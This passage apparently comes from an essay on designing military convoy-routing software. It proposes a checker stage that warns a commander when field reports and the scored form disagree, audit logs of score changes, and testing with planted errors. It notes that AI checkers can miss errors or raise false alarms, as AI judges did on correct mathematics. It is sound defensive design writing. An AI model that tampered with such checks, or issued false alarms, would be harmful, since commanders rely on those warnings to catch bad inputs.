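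For a convoy, it is probably best to have one stage follow the form and another check it. The first stage recommends a road from the fields alone. The second reads the reports and the completed form, and warns the commander when they disagree, but can't change the recommendation. If B's score drops to 1 while the reports still describe two bombs, the software still recommends B but shows the commander a warning beside it. The software should also record who changed each score and when, so that the commander can tell an officer's correction from a stranger's. This design is untested. The checker could miss errors, or it could raise false alarms, as the AI judges did with flawless mathematics, so often that people stop reading them. A buyer should test it with both planted errors and genuine corrections.
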